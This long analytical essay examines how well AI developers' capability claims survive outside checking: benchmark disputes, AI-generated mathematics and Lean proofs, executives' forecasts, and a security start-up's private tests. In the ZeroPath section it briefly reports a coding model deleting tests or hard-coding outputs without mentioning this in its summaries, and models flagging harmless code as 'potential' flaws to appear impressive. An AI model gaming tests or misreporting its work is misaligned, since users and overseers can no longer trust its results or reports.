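OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI first mentioned this in a revision of its paper dated the day of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known. Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI kept some problems back so it could test models independently, but in January 2025 it had not yet verified the 25% figure.

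OpenAI released o3 that April. Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used a stronger scaffold, more computation per answer or a different set of problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* lists 180 problems in the older set and 290 in the newer one.

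The change in the problem set can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Assuming the larger set contained the smaller one, o3 would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, even if it had failed all 110 additional problems.

The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said that the released o3 was a different model and that every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou replied on a livestream that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark results might differ. In the results Crouse lists in *OpenAI's o3*, the released o3 came third on FrontierMath, behind two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini.

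OpenAI's December chart showed two scores, and the lower one was close to what Epoch AI later measured. OpenAI had not invented the higher score, but it became the headline even though it came from a model that customers never got. Epoch AI's low result eases one worry about the funding, because a model trained on the leaked solutions should have scored far above 10%.

### Meta's Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

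Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena's Chatbot Arena leaderboard, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A note on Meta's chart attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The downloadable model was different, and users who tried both noticed that the Arena version wrote longer, chattier answers with many emoji.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and it changed its rules. A few days later, LMArena added the downloadable version, which entered at about 32nd place. Choosing the luckiest of the 27 versions Meta had tested would add roughly 20 points, or several places. A fall of thirty places therefore points to a real difference between the two models, probably more in style than in knowledge.

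Meta responded that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality users reported to services that were still adjusting their software. LeCun's later remark about using different models for different benchmarks fits what LMArena found, but it does not support the separate charge that Meta trained on the tests. Nobody has produced good evidence for that charge.

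### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that lists which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck posted something similar. Neither mentioned that the model had been searching existing literature, although another colleague had explained this in an earlier post.

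Bloom almost at once called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck conceded that the model had found only published solutions, and added that he knew how hard such searches can be.

When checked, the number of newly solved problems fell from ten to zero, a worse result than for o3 or Llama 4. The claim was also the easiest to check, because one person who knew the subject could do it without access to the model. But AI soon did what Weil had described. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had done so more or less autonomously.

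### The denials of a wall

After the press reports of November 2024, several executives denied that progress had hit a wall. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips for training models, told investors that scaling up pretraining still worked. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that scaling would probably continue and that Anthropic still planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus. Google's Sundar Pichai also disagreed that there was a wall, but expected progress to get harder because the easy gains had already been made.

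None of them named a measure or a date, so outsiders had nothing to test. The best check is the loss figures OpenAI released two years later, which show that its pretraining had barely advanced at the time. Altman's post was misleading if readers took it as an answer to the reports about Orion, which concerned pretraining. It was a good forecast about products, because OpenAI announced o3 five weeks later.

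Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus. Huang's statement is more accurate for the industry than for OpenAI, given Google's gains from pretraining for Gemini 3. Pichai's statement matches the later record most closely, mainly because he qualified it.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Models play small, unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal as they go. People could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize verified the record, according to its statement in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

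Both scores are accurate, and the 30-point difference comes from the set-up around the model. The higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do with good elicitation. Only the standard score is suitable for comparison with rivals, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that measure with 79%. A reader who saw only the headline would have ranked the two leading models in the wrong order, at least on this benchmark.

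With o3, four months passed before anyone could compare OpenAI's FrontierMath figure with an independent one. This time an outside body had both results, and OpenAI had no discrepancy to explain afterwards. Both scores are also far above the 1% of eight months earlier.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) very roughly converts that to $100 to $1,000.

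OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. That gives a success rate:

- some progress: 372 of 4,000, or 9.3%
- full solution: 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 5.9% of those attempted

Leech and colleagues take the 63% from OpenAI's own classification, which counts another 27% as solved in special cases. If the failed attempts used as much computation as the successful ones, each published result cost about eleven times the quoted amount, or between $1,000 and $11,000. That is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve. Leech and colleagues also say that 90 of the problems were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open ones, and that at least three results are at the level of a Fields Medal, the most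 famous prize in mathematics.

OpenAI made the first correction itself, withdrawing three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the collection, but that is not a reliable error rate, because few people could have read much of the collection in a day. Still, the great majority of the results have stood.

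The day after the release, Gary Marcus complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its procedure, its training or the failure rate. He was wrong about the failure rate, which can be worked out from the figure of 4,000 attempts. His other two complaints were largely fair. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Marcus concluded that the system might be a step towards general intelligence or might be a clever method that works only where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics results alone can't settle which it is, however many there are.

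OpenAI said it had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The company promised that future releases would have better citations, clearer writing and more proofs that a computer can check.

### What "checked in Lean" means

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the computer confirms that the code proves the statement it contains, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem in the paper.

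Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version is about natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the version as a well-formed statement but will not accept any proof of it.

An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the code defines a type of surface so badly that no surface fits the definition, Lean will accept any theorem about all such surfaces, because no counterexample can exist. Experts can usually spot such a mistake in a short statement, but a statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library.

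For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that have Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had described the files only as code that goes with the papers, and the stronger claim came from people who repeated "checked in Lean". Leech and colleagues counted 42% with a complete certificate and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, and pointed out that anyone could carry them out.

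In practice, an outside checker may need the developer's help. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until he had seen the code run. It ran on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had at least one bug that could have let it accept a false proof, so even this kind of check is not completely reliable.

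### Whether claims shrink when experts look

In September 2026, two weeks before the manuscripts appeared, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, argued that such announcements repeatedly look weaker once they are checked. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Their article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, covers a summer of claims about hacking and mathematics. They think companies talk about "superintelligence" and "rogue models" to make their products look powerful and to avoid responsibility for what those products do.

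InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's evidence for judging claims about AI critically. Security experts attributed the summer's hacking incidents more to OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions than to a model acting on its own. OpenAI's press release about its Astra model impressed mathematicians, but they later found the results less original than they had seemed, and some accused the company of plagiarism. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggested in a public statement that others' work had been borrowed without proper credit.

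Gebru and Bender also cite a joint statement in which several hundred mathematicians warned that the technology industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate what its products can do. The mathematicians urged policymakers to consult experts in the field instead of relying on press releases and popular articles. Like Valentine's argument about benchmark scores, the warning establishes a motive but not how often companies act on it. The advice is sound either way, as Bloom showed when he corrected Weil using only his knowledge of the field.

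Results since September give much less support to their general conclusion. On 26 October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT always needs exponentially growing time. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers found simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own refutation. In November OpenAI posted a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Outside researchers re-proved the faster method behind it, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

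These results also rebut the claim that AI only rediscovers published work. Hundreds of papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and most specialists expected the matrix exponent to be 2. If a refutation of either belief had been published, researchers would not have kept assuming it. Plagiarism is harder to rule out, because a new theorem can still rest on an uncredited idea, which Lean cannot detect.

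Experts with no product to sell have confirmed the models' mathematical ability. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second First Proof test. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026), all specialists in computer-checked mathematics, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems". They are generally optimistic about AI's role in the subject, but deeply concerned by some calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible.

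The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October mathematical results. One of them is a method for the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, that improves on the old one by far too little to be worth using. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he says that dismissing the results for this reason misunderstands how mathematics progresses, because people find uses for new ideas once they understand them. He also wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better.

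Gebru and Bender point out that mathematics and programming are convenient for developers because a computer can check the answers during training. But outsiders can use the same checks, so exaggerations are also easiest to expose in these fields.

### Three ways to check a claim

Some results are easy for outsiders to check. In 1991 the security company RSA published a list of numbers, each the product of two large primes, as a factoring challenge. Finding the factors of these RSA numbers takes enormous effort, but anyone who has them can check them by multiplying them on a laptop in a fraction of a second. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one with 896 bits, or 270 digits. Anyone can check Weis's factors, whether or not his employer wanted good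 publicity. A formal proof can also be checked independently, once someone has read the statement it proves.

Outsiders can check some claims, including most benchmark scores, by rerunning the tests with the same model, questions and set-up. Epoch AI could not exactly repeat OpenAI's test of o3, because OpenAI never sold the version that scored 25%. It could still test the version on sale, and customers often want to know how that one performs.

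Readers have only the developer's word for the remaining claims, including those about loss curves, staff productivity and the abilities of unreleased models. An outside evaluator with privileged access, such as METR at Anthropic, can provide better evidence, but readers then have to trust the evaluator.

Most announcements combine claims of different kinds, and the well-supported ones can make the rest look well supported too. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, PostQuantum.com's report on the RSA records, mentions that the AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. The factors show that the factoring succeeded, but not how the work was divided between the agents and the engineers.

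| Claim | What an outsider can do | How far the check goes |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-896 has these two factors | Multiply them | Complete |
| Claude did much of the work | Read Weis's account | Developer's word |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Run the Lean proof and read its statement | Nearly complete |
| Anthropic's model found its algorithm with no human input | Read Anthropic's account | Developer's word |
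| GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up | Test the released model again | Good, apart from random variation |
| OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of 4,000 problems | Check the 372 manuscripts | Good for the 372, none for the 4,000 |
| o3 scores above 25% on FrontierMath (December 2024) | Test a different version four months later | Poor |

Self-certifying results establish a minimum for what a model can do, and developers choose which ones to announce. To measure how fast models improve, researchers also need the failures, or results from the same test on successive models. The figure of 4,000 attempts was therefore one of the more useful things OpenAI released in October, but unfortunately nobody can check it.

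### Forecasts by company leaders

Claims about the future are easier to check, though only after enough time has passed. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

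| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
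| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers (median): about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was almost alone in predicting the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

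Todd traces his own errors to two assumptions. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that benchmark scores would keep rising by similar numbers of percentage points, so after a rise from 2% to 4% he expected further gains of about two points. The item response formula behind capability indices uses the odds of success instead, and these double between 2% and 4%. Doubling the odds from 10% gives about 18%, so a model that has just gained two points near the bottom of the scale may soon gain eight.

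Todd's comparison has weaknesses because he chose the questions, several of which concern mathematics and programming, and scored a contest he had taken part in. Company leaders also tend to speak loosely, so a generous grader could score their claims too favorably. Still, biased question selection could hardly explain revenue that beat the forecast five months early. The 25% FrontierMath score that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024 also fits his rule, since the best score had reached 40% a year later.

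Todd's rule applies to forecasts, and a company leader whose predictions come true slightly late can still oversell the model currently on sale. Not all of Todd's own forecasts were cautious. He expected frontier developers' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point.

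## Private tests by users and the case of a security start-up

Customers can check a developer's announcement themselves by trying each new model on their own work. Dean Valentine's security start-up, ZeroPath, did this with nearly every major release. His report on the results, *On Recent AI Model Progress* (Valentine, 2025), became one of the best-known arguments that models had stopped getting more useful. He published it on the company's website on 24 March, then reposted it on the forum LessWrong as "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit". It went viral there, according to Romero (2025) in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*.

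### Why he thought security was a good test

ZeroPath's product searches a company's code for flaws an attacker could exploit. Valentine and three friends hoped it would take over much of the work of penetration testers, the people companies pay to attack their software. At the time, most public tests of models' security skills consisted of questions about isolated fragments of code, or explicit challenges involving web applications of under a thousand lines. Valentine thought these tests left out everything that makes the real job hard.

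A real codebase is too big for a model to read at once, so the model has to work out which files matter. It also has to infer the software's security model, the often unwritten rules about who may do what. In an online shop, for example, customers may see their own orders and managers may see everyone's. Then it has to understand the code well enough to notice where it fails to enforce those rules. Suppose the order page checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the order belongs to that visitor. Every line works as written, but a customer can read a stranger's order by changing the order number in the web address.

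This work differs from the narrow programming exercises on which models were improving fastest, so Valentine considered it a good test of whether their gains generalised. An improvement at ZeroPath would have been good evidence that they did, but a lack of improvement is harder to interpret because the cause could be the model, the scaffold or the test.

### What ZeroPath found

The company started in June 2024 with GPT-4o. When it switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results on its new internal benchmark immediately began to saturate. The tool made fewer basic mistakes and got better at describing flaws and judging their severity. An October 2024 update, usually nicknamed Claude 3.6, brought a small gain, and Claude 3.7 an even smaller one. No other model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the benchmark or to the team's ability to find new bugs. ZeroPath's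 scanner had improved a lot since August, but Valentine credited ordinary engineering for that.

The scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers OpenAI's models, rank the same changes of model almost in reverse:

| Change of model | Gain on the index | Effect at ZeroPath |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | Large improvement |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet | 2.9 | Small improvement |
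| Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6 | Smaller improvement |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet to o1 | 9.6 | Worse as the main model |

Errors of a point or two in the index can't explain this. Either the index and ZeroPath's work depended on different abilities, or ZeroPath was not using the later models as well as it could have.

Valentine had hesitated to publish because he feared the result would reflect badly on his team. Then founders in other industries, who had also gone through the start-up programme Y Combinator, told him they kept seeing impressive benchmarks followed by mediocre results. Their accounts make it less likely that the result came from a mistake specific to ZeroPath. The companies' disappointing results could still have a shared cause, since companies that built their products around the same 2024 models may all have ended up with prompts that suit those models best.

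Valentine gave no scores and did not say how many flaws the benchmark contained or how often he ran it. Readers therefore can't tell how large an improvement his test could have missed.

### Three explanations

Valentine first considered cheating, though only as a partial explanation. He mentioned the founders' motives and pointed out that nearly every benchmark in OpenAI's and Anthropic's launch announcements had a public test set, so the models could have seen the answers. One of the first replies cited Kagi's unpublished questions, on which newer models also did better.

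His second explanation was that benchmark scores no longer showed how useful a model was. He compared benchmarks to Raven's matrices, an intelligence test made of visual puzzles. A person's score on that test helps predict how well they will do at other things, partly because people don't train for it. But developers train models on tasks that resemble benchmarks, so a model with a high score may lack the other abilities that a high-scoring person would usually have.

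Valentine said he would rather watch Claude play Pokémon, a long video game in which the model must sometimes recall what it learned half an hour earlier. A commenter replied with a chart in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further than its predecessors, a clear advance on the measure Valentine preferred. Another commenter warned that the results depend heavily on the scaffold and on how well a model has memorised guides to the game.

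The third explanation was that models try to look good instead of following instructions. Security engineers at large companies already have more reports than they can handle, so ZeroPath told its models to report only flaws that an attacker could reach in a running service. The models followed this instruction only some of the time. They would flag a database query as dangerous because the program assembled it from pieces of text, even when no attacker could exploit it. They often called these problems "potential", which suggested to Valentine that they had not misunderstood the code. He thought training had taught them to sound clever in conversation, where pointing out a possible problem is more impressive than confirming that the code is fine.

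This habit does more damage in an automated product than in a chat. In an invented example, a scanner divides a codebase with ten real flaws into 2,000 pieces:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws found | 5 | 7 |
| Pieces that set off a false alarm | 5% | 8% |
| False alarms | 100 | 160 |
| Share of reports that are real | 4.8% | 4.2% |

The newer model finds two more flaws than the older one, but an engineer has to read 62 more reports to get them. Many engineers would prefer the older model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had a similar problem. A programmer commented under the post that it cheated almost every time he used it in Claude Code, for instance by deleting tests or replacing a function with a constant, and never mentioned this in its summary.

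Better prompts can solve part of the problem. One developer got good results by telling models to "give up" under certain conditions. If instructions like that are enough, the models already had the ability, and the benchmarks measured it accurately.

### The replies

Several commenters doubted the test rather than the models, because later models had little room to improve if Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored near the maximum. But saturation can't fully explain the result. The number of new bugs a team can find in other people's software has no such maximum, and Valentine saw no significant gain there either.

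Others suspected that ZeroPath's scaffold was holding newer models back. By March 2025 the company had spent months improving its software around the models it already used, which gave those models an advantage over any new one. One commenter said that it is sensible for a business to put each new model into its existing scaffold, but that the result may understate what the model can do. A developer who did the same kind of security work confirmed Valentine's results, but added that his team had not seriously adapted its prompts to OpenAI's reasoning models and was unsure whether the problem lay in the models or the prompts.

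A scaffold can also hide improvement in a specific skill. The maker of the coding agent Codebuff attributed much of the progress on SWE-bench to models getting better at using tools to find the relevant code. Given the same code to read, newer models were only somewhat better than older ones. A scanner that chooses the code for the model would therefore miss much of the improvement.

Developers may not have been working on security. One reply pointed out that security work brings in less money than general programming and could alarm governments. Most of the previous year's gains had also come from post-training, which often targets particular fields. If developers had not targeted security, Valentine's tests showed that the models generalised poorly, as he claimed, but not that the scores were dishonest.

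The tasks may also have been too long. One commenter doubted that a professional could do them in anything close to an hour, and another thought it would take an expert at least a few days to find important flaws in an unfamiliar codebase. METR's horizons show how this could conceal progress. The curve that fits GPT-5, shifted to match other models' horizons, gives these rough chances of success on an eight-hour task:

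| Model | Release | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 7% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 58% |

The horizon doubled from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, but the chance of finishing the long task rose by less than five percentage points, which a small company could easily overlook. The real slope differs between models, and METR's tasks are tidier than ZeroPath's, so only the general pattern matters.

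An OpenAI employee who ran the company's evaluations of o3 told Valentine that he was saying "bullshit" when he meant "narrow". The employee called the evidence of progress in mathematics and tightly defined programming overwhelming, but admitted that the public evidence for broader tasks was weaker. The word "narrow" fits Valentine's observations better than his title does. But not everyone outside programming shared his experience. Someone at a market research firm wrote that, in about six months, models had gone from being worth an hour's training session to automating about half of the firm's work.

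Valentine edited the post because he thought its wording exaggerated his difficulties with newer models. In the discussion, he confirmed that 3.7 was better than 3.6, though underwhelming, and ZeroPath had made 3.7 its main model. The company had not tried GPT-4.5, which was too expensive to deploy, although a commenter estimated that a test would cost only a few hundred dollars. Valentine also believed the models levelled off below the standard of human professionals, but he based this on the kinds of mistakes they made and had not given people the same tasks. With these corrections, his evidence shows that progress slowed on one difficult task between August 2024 and March 2025.

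### "Completely different"

A commenter on the post later asked whether Valentine's experience had changed since the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. The reply, apparently from Valentine himself, was "Completely different". It described the flaws ZeroPath was finding with OpenAI's latest Codex models, which are specialised for programming, as "crazy", but gave no figures. ZeroPath sells a product built on such models and benefits if people think they are powerful, but it had the same interest in March 2025, when Valentine wrote the opposite. In March 2026 another commenter reported a similar impression from friends who audit software for the Solana blockchain. They attributed a sudden run of large rewards for reported flaws to better AI models.

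Programmers in other fields noticed a change at about the same time. In a note of 4 January, Willison (2026) called November 2025 an inflection point for programming. Opus 4.5 was the first model that usually did the right thing by default when Willison used it in Claude Code. Claude Code was already nine months old, so the new model probably accounted for most of the difference.

Willison did not notice the change at first. When his early access to Opus 4.5 ran out in the middle of a project, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. His favourite quick test, which asks for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, did not reveal the change either. GPT-5.1's drawings looked worse to him than GPT-5's because the wheels had fewer spokes, yet he later counted GPT-5.1 among the models that brought the change.

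Willison has collected similar accounts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically have since. Max Woolf, a sceptic, gave the agents increasingly ambitious projects and found the new models an order of magnitude better than those of a few months earlier. The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software company, estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for a data project that he did with Claude as a favour to a friend.

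These observers read one another's work, and none of them timed a fixed set of tasks. Many programmers also spent the December holidays experimenting with the new tools, so some of the improvement they noticed may have come from having time to learn how to use them. But their accounts are still good evidence that the agents became useful for much more programming work around then, because the observers describe work the agents finished, and several of them had previously been unimpressed. Even Willison took weeks to recognise the change, which is also a reason not to trust anyone's verdict from the week of a release.

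Verdicts can also become outdated quickly. Willison has since identified two more turning points, in the summer and autumn of 2026. That September he reassured an audience that designing an enjoyable game still required a human. Weeks later he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his dull strategy game much more fun, and after 12 hours of testing and adjustments it succeeded.

### Whether the model or the scaffold deserves the credit

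ZeroPath's own record makes the change there harder to date. On 21 October 2025, a month before Opus 4.5, the company announced on its blog that it had found 170 verified problems in curl, a data-transfer program used by huge numbers of devices. It was therefore already getting strong results with earlier models, which supports Valentine's point about engineering.

In May 2026 ZeroPath went further, arguing in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026) that the scaffold matters more than the model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had just found one new low-severity vulnerability in curl, whereas a researcher using ZeroPath and other AI scanners had earlier helped the project fix nearly 170 problems.

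The comparison is unfair to Mythos, because the earlier tools had already led to fixes for many of the flaws it might have found. curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools, mainly ZeroPath, AISLE and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Only a dozen or so of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. At that rate, 170 fixes would include about eight vulnerabilities, which is the number to compare with the one Mythos found. Stenberg's account confirms that the scanners, including ZeroPath's, were useful. But the curl results can't show whether the model or the scaffold mattered more, since both differed between the two searches.

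OpenAI now sells its own security tool, so the argument that developers neglect this field no longer holds. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a rapid advance in models' attack skills since April 2026. If developers now train models for security work, gains at ZeroPath are weaker evidence of generalisation than they would have been in March 2025.

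### How to design a private test

A company that wants to repeat Valentine's experiment first needs tasks whose answers are not in the models' training data. Recently discovered flaws are a good source. For *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", a programmer took nine flaws that Mythos had found, gave other models the code from just before each repair, and asked them to find the flaws without hints. All nine flaws were believed to be newer than the models' training data.

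The choice of flaws still affected the comparison. Mythos would get full marks because the set contained only flaws it had found. The programmer also used Claude Opus 4.7 to check that a model told where to look could recognise each flaw, which removed any that Opus could not understand. A fairer set would include flaws found by people and by several models.

The tasks must also be of middling difficulty. ZeroPath's first benchmark was nearly too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a later one is too hard. *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes this later test, which gives agents the current source code of some of the most important software on the internet, with no hints or internet access, and checks whether they can run their own commands on the target. The models available in July 2026 scored zero, according to Valentine. He designed the test as an alarm, and it may be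 a good one, but it can't measure the rate of progress because models could improve a great deal without scoring above zero.

Each model also needs its own prompts, as another ZeroPath study shows. Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, used 435 vulnerable functions, or short units of code, from real software, each paired with its repaired version. A model got a pair right if it reported a flaw in the vulnerable version and none in the repaired one. Walker tried four prompts:

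| Model and prompt | Pairs right | Known flaw found | Repaired functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, yes or no (2024 study) | 12.9% | – | – |
| Opus 4.6, list the flaws | 13.6% | 27.1% | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.6, with some evidence | 19.3% | 25.1% | 36.6% |
| Opus 4.6, with detailed evidence | 20.1% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| Opus 4.6, with detailed evidence and a second AI check | 23.2% | 28.5% | 43.2% |

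A tester who used only the plainest prompt would have concluded that models had barely improved in the two years since GPT-4. Better prompts added nearly ten points with no change to the model. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough because listing flaws is harder than answering yes or no. The collection has also been public since 2024, so Opus may have been trained on some of it. The study tests single functions, which leave out most of what Valentine considered hard, so it can't show how much models have improved at ZeroPath's real work.

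To compare models fairly, a tester should spend about the same effort adapting the prompts to each one, using flaws that don't count towards the score. Recording the result with the old prompts is also useful, because it shows whether switching models today would help. The result with the adapted prompts better measures what the model can do.

Walker's results also show why one run is not enough. With the second AI check, Opus found 83 of the 435 known flaws in all three runs, but 77 others in only one or two. Any two runs differed on an average of 51 flaws. At that rate, in a test with 60 flaws, the results for about seven would change between runs even with the same model. The total score was much steadier, ranging from 27.6% to 28.7%, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

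The scoring needs a check that a model can't pass just by sounding convincing. The repaired twins provide one, since a model that calls everything dangerous finds every flaw but gets no pairs right. The security developer who replied to Valentine required the model to supply an input that triggers the flaw, then used a program that records which lines of code run to confirm that the input reached the right line. This proves that the line can be reached, but not that an attacker could do damage there.

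BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which agents attack 100 web systems, some of them private, without seeing the source code. A system counts as solved only when the agent has proved every step from the first break-in to the end of the attack. Testers should count refusals separately in all these tests, because a model that refuses security work may still be able to do it.

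### How many flaws a test needs

Suppose an older model finds 30 of 60 known flaws and a newer one finds 36 of a different 60 of the same kind. A rise from 50% to 60% looks like clear progress. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two such scores, is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

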